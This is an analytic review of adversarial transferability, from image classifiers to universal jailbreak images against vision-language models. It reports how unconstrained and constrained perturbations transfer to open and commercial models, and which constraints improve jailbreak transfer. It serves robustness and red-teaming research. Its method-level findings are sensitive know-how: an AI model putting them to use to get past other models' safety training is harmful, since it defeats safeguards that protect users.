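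These arguments use linear approximations, which hold only for small changes to an image. When the changes have no size limit, the image can move far beyond that range, where extra freedom could still hurt transfer in ways the linear example misses. The arguments do show that the number of possible images alone is not enough to predict transfer.

### A jailbreak is closer to a targeted attack

The comparison with classifiers also depends on the attacker's goal. The PGD images above came from untargeted attacks, but a jailbreak has to make the model comply with a specific request, which is closer to a targeted attack. Plain targeted attacks on classifiers hardly transfer either, so the VLM results look much less unusual when compared with those.

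*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) argues that an image classifier usually has far fewer categories than input dimensions, so regions belonging to different categories tend to lie close together. When the output space has more dimensions than the attacker controls, there may be no input near a typical one that produces a particular wrong output. A VLM's possible replies vastly outnumber a classifier's 1,000 labels, although many different replies would count as a successful jailbreak.

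Targeted attacks on classifiers transferred far better with random resizing. If attacks on vision-language models behave similarly, constraints on the pattern should help them transfer too.

### What constraints change

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL. The attack has no limit on perturbation size, but it constrains the image with random transformations, a total variation penalty and a restriction on extreme pixel values. Its objective is also looser than those of earlier attacks, since it accepts a range of wordings in the reply.

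To isolate the effect of the constraints, they removed all three and kept the looser objective. The targets were two other Qwen models, LLaVA-1.6 and GLM-4.1V, and the requests came from two collections, SafeBench and AdvBench. These are success rates in per cent, with the gain in percentage points:

| Requests | Image | Surrogate | Mean of four targets | Targets' gain over no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
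| SafeBench | None | 15.9 | 40.8 | – |
| SafeBench | Without constraints | 89.8 | 52.0 | 11 |
| SafeBench | With constraints | 81.6 | 71.8 | 31 |
| AdvBench | None | 10.2 | 26.0 | – |
| AdvBench | Without constraints | 63.3 | 29.9 | 4 |
| AdvBench | With constraints | 72.7 | 57.6 | 32 |

(The paper gives 25.5% as the AdvBench average without an image, but its figures for the four models average 26.0%.)

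The raw SafeBench rate of 52.0% overstates how well the unconstrained image transfers, because the targets already complied with 40.8% of the requests without an adversarial image. The unconstrained image added only 11 points, while the constrained image added 31. On the surrogate, the constraints reduced the gain from 74 points to 66.

LLaVA-1.6 accounts for much of the high baseline. It complied with 92.1% of the SafeBench requests without an image, 83.8% with the unconstrained image and 88.3% with the constrained one, so it complied slightly less often with either image. On the other three targets, the unconstrained image raised compliance by an average of 18 points and the constrained image by 43.

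The baseline also depends on how the requests are worded. The no-image row in this comparison seems to keep the attack's special wording, and GLM-4.1V complied with only 7.6% of those requests. In another test with no attack, it complied with 46.0%. With the unconstrained image, it complied with 47.6%, which is 40 points above the first baseline but only 1.6 points above the second.

Constraints weakened the attack on the surrogate in some tests, but on AdvBench the constrained image did better than the unconstrained one on the surrogate as well, by about 9 points. A likely reason is that Cui and colleagues made the images with a small sample of SafeBench requests, so AdvBench also tests whether an image generalises to a different kind of request. Constraints may help with that too, and the benefit could outweigh the loss of attack strength.

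The experiment used one finished image for each version of the attack, so the differences between rows may partly reflect luck in the optimisation. Testing the same image on more models or requests doesn't average that out. Repeating the experiment with several images per version would show how large this effect is.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Cui and colleagues judged replies with the HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected for their own study because it often disagreed with their judgement. But the effect on AdvBench was also clear under a second scoring system, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful reply is from 0 to 1. The average score for the four targets rose from 0.06 with no attack to 0.45 with the full attack.

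### Which constraint does the work?

The total variation penalty seems to be responsible for only a small part of the gain. Cui and colleagues varied its strength and tested the images on two of the targets, with these SafeBench success rates in per cent:

| Smoothness penalty | Qwen-VL | GLM-4.1V | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 70.5 | 65.9 |
| Weak | 77.8 | 67.0 | 72.4 |
| As in the main experiments | 72.7 | 66.0 | 69.4 |
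| Strong | 65.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |

The best result on GLM-4.1V came with no penalty. With all three constraints removed, the mean for these two models was 48.4%. Using random transformations and the restricted pixel range without the penalty raised it to 65.9%, and the penalty used in the main experiments added only 3.5 points. The paper has no separate results for the transformations and the pixel range.

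The unconstrained image has no recognisable structure. Of the constraints, the transformations produced shapes that resemble writing, and the smoothness penalty made these shapes more coherent. Cui and colleagues argue that such shapes affect many VLMs because developers commonly train these models to read text in pictures. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the shapes cause the transfer.

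This matters for the degrees-of-freedom conjecture because random transformations and a smoothness penalty do not rule out any images. The restricted pixel range rules out many but still leaves vastly more than 10¹⁰⁴. Transfer improved because the search favoured different patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore probably right about the remedy, even though the number of possible images poorly explains the problem.

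*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) removed bands of detail from a jailbreak image at different stages of its optimisation. Between 150 and 250 iterations, the image's effect on the surrogate depended mainly on broad patterns. By 750 iterations, removing a single band of fine detail made the attack fail. This suggests that a long run can shift an attack towards fine patterns, possibly ones specific to the surrogate, although the experiment did not measure transfer over the same period.

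### Two claims about rough loss surfaces

Cui and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks overfitted because their standard objective, cross-entropy, has a rough loss surface with many sharp peaks and dips. They also say that their own constraints make the surface rougher. If roughness caused overfitting, the constraints should have made transfer worse.

Three versions of the attack help to separate the two claims. These are the SafeBench success rates, in per cent:

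| Constraints | Objective | Surrogate | Mean of four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Looser | 89.8 | 52.0 |
| Yes | Standard | 72.4 | 55.8 |
| Yes | Looser | 81.6 | 71.8 |

The version with the looser, supposedly smoother objective and no constraints has the largest gap between surrogate and targets. The version with constraints and the standard objective, which should have the roughest surface, has the lowest surrogate success rate and a much narrower gap. It also transfers slightly better than the unconstrained version, and on AdvBench it is about 10 points ahead.

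The two claims fit together if roughness mainly makes the search harder. On a rough surface, an attack can get stuck before it finds a strong image, which would lower its success on every model. That matches the second and third rows, where the looser objective improved results on both the surrogate and the targets. The constraints would then determine which patterns the attack uses, and the looser objective would help it find strong ones. This supports combining the constraints with the looser objective, but not the claim that roughness is why earlier attacks overfitted.

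The missing fourth version, with the standard objective and no constraints, is the closest to the earlier attacks. Without it, nobody can tell how much of those attacks' overfitting the objective caused. The plots of the loss surface don't show this either, since they compare the two objectives but not the surface with and without constraints. They also cover only two random directions, and the two losses have different scales.

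Lin, Paren and colleagues also attribute poor transfer to sharp loss surfaces. Changing the pixels of their jailbreak image by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make the attack fail on its own surrogate. But that change followed the gradient, and an ordinary photograph can also lose its correct label after a change of about that size in its worst direction, so this fragility is not specific to images that fail to transfer.

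### Size limits and commercial models

Limiting the size of the perturbation isn't enough to make adversarial images transfer reliably between VLMs. Lin, Paren and colleagues allowed changes of at most 32/255, made 100 different images on LLaVA-1.5, and counted a request as successful if any of the 100 worked. Even so, the plain attack succeeded on only 5% of one set of requests with Qwen2.5-VL and 1% with Llama 3.2 Vision.

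Success on three other open models was much higher, between 53% and 84%. With one image instead of 100, it fell to between 26% and 53%. The main results don't include the same requests without an adversarial image, so the models may have complied with some of them anyway. On Idefics3, one of these three models, reducing the attack's reliance on fine detail and on the surrogate's early layers raised success from 53% to 64%.

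On the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were mostly near zero, with or without these changes. Lin, Paren and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models, but the improvement is relative, so a rise from 1% to 2% of requests would count as 100%.

Cui and colleagues did test commercial models without an attack, using requests that left out the most harmful subjects. The success rates are in per cent:

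| Model | No attack | With the constrained image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The image had a moderate effect on the three smaller models and almost none on GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often than it did without the attack. Judging from the percentages, each test appears to have had about 50 requests, so the gain would be one request on GPT-5 and only five to seven on each of the smaller models.

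Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the difference in size between those models and the surrogate. In tests with open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target. But commercial models also differ in their safety training and may have additional filters, so size is only one possible reason.

Other studies have reported better transfer between VLMs, but for attacks with different goals. Gupta and colleagues note that some of these attacks aim to provoke any toxic output, or use a separate image for each request, which may be easier than making one image that overrides refusals in general. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that by September 2026 perturbations made on open image encoders could change how commercial models describe images. This differs from overriding safety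 training, because a model can describe the wrong scene and still refuse every harmful request.

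## What two models must share for a perturbation to transfer

An attacker chooses the surrogate and the optimisation, but the perturbation transfers only if it also affects the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) showed that the two models' gradients give a first estimate of whether it will.

### The angle between two gradients

Write ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels and g for the target's, both at the original image. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about g·δ. Under an L2 limit of ε, the best perturbation on the surrogate is εĝ/‖ĝ‖, so

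gain on the target ≈ ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target itself would gain ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of that gain that a transfer attack keeps. In the linear example, ‖g‖ is √10 and cos θ is 0.1, which gives the familiar 0.32ε.

An L∞ attack uses only the signs of ĝ, and its gain on the target is ε times the sum of gᵢ·sign(ĝᵢ). If the signs of g and ĝ agree at pixel values that carry 57% of the target's total absolute gradient, the attack keeps 57% − 43% = 14% of the possible gain.

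A perturbation can transfer even when it aligns only weakly with the target model's loss gradient, because the usual size limits allow perturbations much larger than a direct attack needs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Ravikumar and colleagues, PGD perturbations were about eight times as long as the smallest successful ones. If the loss were linear and both networks equally easy to fool, a cosine of 0.13 between the perturbation and the target's gradient would be enough for the PGD images to transfer.

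*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) describes how researchers came to doubt that similar decision boundaries cause transfer, partly because swapping surrogate and target changes the success rate, while similarity is the same in both directions. The formula answers this objection because the gain depends on ‖g‖ as well as the cosine. Swapping the models leaves the cosine unchanged, but ‖g‖ belongs to the target alone, so the gain changes.

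Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android apps. They trained more and less regularised versions of support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. For the digits, the surrogate and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar their perturbations were, and the closer a transferred attack came to the strength of one made directly on the target.

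Heavily regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Heavily regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues connect this with the variance of the surrogate's loss at a fixed point:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the loss and E averages over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. When V is large, much of the loss surface that the attacker climbs depends on which sample the surrogate happened to be trained on. This describes surrogate overfitting in statistical terms. It is unclear how far the advice to regularise extends. Demontis and colleagues regularised their neural networks with weight decay, but Gubri and colleagues later found that increasing weight decay beyond the target's level made ResNet-50 a worse surrogate.

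An attack can transfer between two models even if they haven't learned the same thing. On the digits, attacks from most other models easily fooled the random forests, and Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find out why. One tree distinguished 8 from 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this on every path through a tree. On the Android apps, where the attack could add only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

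Whether a perturbation transfers also depends on the original image. Katzir and Elovici trained a surrogate and 100 targets that differed only in their starting weights, and made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digits. For each version they computed the share of targets that it fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all versions, but averaged only 0.02 among versions of the same digit. The perturbations barely crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, so a likely reason is that some digits were already close to the boundary in most of the networks.

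### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that even networks with different starting weights have gradients that align across thousands of pixels, because they learn from similar data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the category well but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, so different networks learn many of the same fragile ones.

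They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is greater than zero.
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary may first change each image, within the limit, to make y·f(x + δ) as small as possible.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For example, if y·f(x) averages 0.3 and the adversary can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average becomes −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong category.

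To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled. They chose a wrong category for each training picture, perturbed the picture until a standard network gave it that label, and then stored it under that label. A picture of a dog might therefore still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The accuracies are in per cent:

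| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more convincing result because everything a person can see in those pictures points to a wrong answer. If all dogs are labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will call real dogs cats. To get 43.7% right, the new network must have learned from the perturbations.

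The result with random labels is more open to doubt, because the perturbation also adds faint robust features of the chosen category. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that these features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

To test the link with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. Five architectures are a small sample, and one might score high on both measures because it resembles ResNet-50 in other respects. Still, one would expect this result if the perturbations contain patterns that several architectures use.

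### Adversarial images without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that work on one network and on almost no others. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f(x), chosen label) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x), correct label)

The first term makes the surrogate f misclassify the image, while the second keeps ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, classifying it correctly. In the linear example, this amounts to removing the shared part u from the perturbation and keeping v, the part specific to the surrogate.

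All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Nakkiran tested transfer on a new network outside the group of ten, and also repeated the shifted-label experiment. The figures are percentages:

| Attack | Surrogate success | Transfer | Retrained network, correct labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
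| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the shifted rule, labeling real dogs as the next category, and learned nothing useful about the correct labels. The images fooled the surrogate almost as reliably as PGD's did, so an attack's success on the surrogate does not indicate which kind of image it has made.

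Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

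In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that some adversarial images come from such flaws, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed out that a new network also learns nothing from images that don't transfer, as their account implies. They also wrote that networks trained on their own shifted-label pictures learn the invisible association better than the visible one. Nakkiran's L2 results agree, at 33.2% for the invisible association and 27.3% for the visible one, but the L∞ results go the other way, at 23.7% and 40.4%. How much a network learns from a perturbation evidently depends on how the attacker makes it.

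### Measuring which kind an attack uses

In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to sort adversarial images into these two kinds. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and average the copies' output probabilities. The score of an adversarial image is

distance between the averages for x and x_adv ÷ typical distance between real images of the two categories

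The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. At a score of 1, the other copies respond as if the picture had really changed category. At a score near 0 they hardly respond, and Crawford and colleagues call such an image an adversarial bug.

They attacked ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with 100-step targeted PGD. These are the percentages of successful images that scored below 0.1, where a dash means that the paper does not list the combination:

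| ε | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks rely heavily on bugs and stronger ones mostly on features. But the score depends on the size of a perturbation as well as its kind. An image that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may use patterns that every copy responds to, yet change the other copies' outputs too little to score 0.1. The minimum-size attacks discussed earlier failed to transfer for much the same reason. Some of the fall from 64.3% to 0.2% may therefore come from an increase in the size of the perturbations rather than a change in their kind.

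The retraining test is better evidence that two kinds exist. Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment and reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. When they made the pictures with Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance.

They also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from the networks' training. Ordinary PGD images at 16/255 kept their chosen wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original picture's label. Both tests used images designed not to transfer, so they don't show that the low-scoring PGD images at 1/255 are also bugs.

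An attack can overfit its surrogate because its objective doesn't favour weaknesses that other models share over bugs specific to the surrogate. Regularisation may add that preference. If bugs rarely survive a crop or a rotation, an attack that averages over random transformations gains little from them and has to exploit weaknesses that survive better.

The SAM results fit this explanation. SAM cut the share of low-scoring images by more than half at 1/255, but the average L2 change needed to disturb features that the copies share stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. SAM seems to remove the surrogate's peculiarities but leave the shared weaknesses, which would explain why Gubri and colleagues found SAM networks such good surrogates.

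### Different architectures

Crawford and colleagues compared copies of one architecture, the case where transfer is easiest. When architectures differ, a pattern can be a real feature of the data and still matter to only some of the models. In the 2026 benchmark, plain I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled other convolutional networks more than twice as often as they fooled transformers. Convolutional networks and transformers may rely on different predictive patterns, so bugs may not explain the whole gap.

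ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT must still have much in common, because OPS images made on the same ResNet-50 usually fooled ViT as well. The ResNet's gradients therefore contain enough information to fool ViT, although the plain attack uses little of it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) reached a similar result by making the surrogate robust to very small perturbations, which substantially improved targeted transfer, even between convolutional networks and transformers.

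*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a reason why such different models might overlap. Fragile features could respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the object, or to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The paper favours the second explanation. If so, any good classifier of cats might share the weakness, whatever its architecture, whereas a dataset artefact would affect only models trained on that dataset.

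Most experiments can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of similar architectures, because the surrogate and target are trained on the same images. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?*, Inkawhich (2021) calls this overlap in training data a significant implicit assumption of the standard tests. A transfer rate measured on ImageNet may depend as much on the shared training set as on anything the architectures have in common.

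### The same function through different representations

Features describe what a network responds to, but not how it stores that information. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces adversarial vulnerability to the way networks pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, which makes the concepts interfere with one another. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes failed transfer partly to differences between models' internal representations.

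Gupta and colleagues use representations, the numbers a network computes internally, to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between VLMs. They argue that attacks on the data, such as changed pixels or words, can transfer, while attacks that change representations directly transfer only if the two models' representations line up.

Suppose one network turns an image into the two numbers (a, b) and outputs a. A second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (b, a), and outputs the second of them. Both networks therefore give the same output for every image. Altering an image to raise a raises both outputs, but adding 1 to the first stored number in each network changes only the first network's output.

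The general version has H internal numbers. The first network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation and w a list of weights. The second uses

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The two Qs cancel, so w̃·φ̃(x) = w·φ(x) for every image, and any change to the pixels has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Now let the attacker add δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). Under an L2 limit, the best attack on the first network is δ = εw/‖w‖. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

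R = w·(Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This is the same cosine that Demontis and colleagues derived for pixels, applied to an internal layer.

If Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/H. R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/H. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is

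average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With H = 4,096, a common size for language models, that is about 1.2%. Half the time, this effect works against the attacker. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound on the probability of a large R, which puts the chance that R exceeds 10% in size below three in a billion for this H.

### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They took 20 pictures from one category and looked for a single perturbation that would cause all of them to be classified as another. They applied it either to the pixels or to the output of one of four layers, and optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks.

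The pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on the remaining networks as on the surrogates. The internal perturbations had little or no effect on the remaining networks, except occasionally at the first layer. A larger ε strengthened the internal attacks on the surrogates without improving transfer, possibly because, under the rotation model, doubling the perturbation only doubles an effect that is close to zero and may have the wrong sign. Using more surrogates didn't improve transfer either.

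The pixel attacks were allowed unusually large perturbations. Their limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the smallest limit is about four times the usual 16/255, and the largest allows any change to the image. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is clear, but the experiment doesn't show that pixel attacks transfer this well at ordinary sizes.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed straight into the model in place of words. They optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with the same internal dimension. These attacks almost never transferred, but they did transfer among 13 versions of a Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training.

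Two measures of similarity help to explain the difference. The cosine between two models' internal vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for the related Llama versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relative arrangement of a whole set of inputs in each model, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change CKA, so two models can have nearly perfect CKA and still store everything in different directions, as in the proof.

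Gupta and colleagues compared VLMs and found that the connector's output vectors for the same picture differed between every pair of models. By the last layer, VLMs built on the same language model represented the pictures similarly again. The researchers then skipped the image encoder and connector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model. These attacks transferred, and the researchers concluded that the connector stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring.

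In that experiment, the attacker also inserts the optimised vectors into the target, which an attacker using only a picture can't do. The experiment shows that the language models react to the same vectors, but not that any single picture could produce those vectors in two different VLMs.

### Is an image a representation-level input?

The explanation for VLMs depends on treating an image as a change to the model's internal numbers. Gupta and colleagues call text the true data of a VLM and compare an image to a brain implant. A later version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that words enter every model through a shared set of discrete tokens, while each VLM passes images through its own connector.

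The proof doesn't support this step. Pixels are as public as words, and by the paper's own definition, changing them is a data attack. Let J describe how the vectors entering the language model change with the pixels, and let h be the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors. The gradient for the pixels is then Jᵀh. If a second VLM uses a rotated representation, J becomes Q⁻¹J and h becomes Qᵀh, and its pixel gradient is

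(Q⁻¹J)ᵀ(Qᵀh) = JᵀQQᵀh = Jᵀh

The rotation cancels, so the image transfers perfectly. Image classifiers also have their own internal representations, yet pixel attacks transfer between them. If an image jailbreak fails on a second VLM, the two VLMs must respond differently to the image itself, which mismatched representations alone don't imply.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Training forces a connector to convert ordinary photographs into a form that its language model can use, but does little to constrain how it handles images unlike any photograph. Two connectors could therefore process photographs similarly but an optimised noise pattern quite differently. Unconstrained jailbreak images would then depend on connector behaviour that training leaves largely undetermined.

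This version fits the results of Schaeffer and colleagues. Their adversarial images did not transfer even between VLMs with the same image encoder, unless the connectors had also started from identical weights.

But a mismatch between connectors doesn't always prevent transfer, because Cui and colleagues later got images made on one VLM to work on several others without aligning anything inside the models. *X-Transfer Attacks*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, presents a single perturbation that deceives various versions of CLIP, a widely used family of image encoders, and also VLMs built on them. The perturbation still works with different connectors, though misleading a model about a picture is a different goal from overriding its refusals.

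Gupta and colleagues noted that some earlier image attacks that transferred use meaningful content instead of noise. FigStep, for example, puts an incomplete list in the image and asks the model to fill it in. Such an attack doesn't require the models' connectors to process noise in the same way, because every VLM that can read text in an image will respond to the words.

The rule that data attacks transfer also has exceptions. Plain targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers hardly transfer, even though they change pixels. Anwar et al., in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Attacks on the inputs transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random seed, although the models did equally well on normal inputs.

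An attack can target a model's internal representation and still transfer. Inkawhich notes that some of the best transfer attacks on classifiers choose pixel changes for their effect on an intermediate layer of the surrogate. The target model then receives an image and computes its own representation of it, whereas Gupta and colleagues' internal attacks insert values from the surrogate into a network that represents information differently.

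The transfer of text attacks also depends on how similar two models are internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports tests of 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models, in which transfer depended on how similarly two models represented harmless prompts and how strong the jailbreak was on its source model. Training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts alone made their representations more similar and increased transfer. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those written in cipher.

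Gupta and colleagues measured how similarly VLMs represent ordinary pictures, which is only indirect evidence about how they respond to a perturbation. The most direct test would be to compare two VLMs' pixel gradients. Measuring the cosine between these gradients along the path of a plain attack, and again along the path of a constrained one, would show whether the constraints move the image in directions that both models share.
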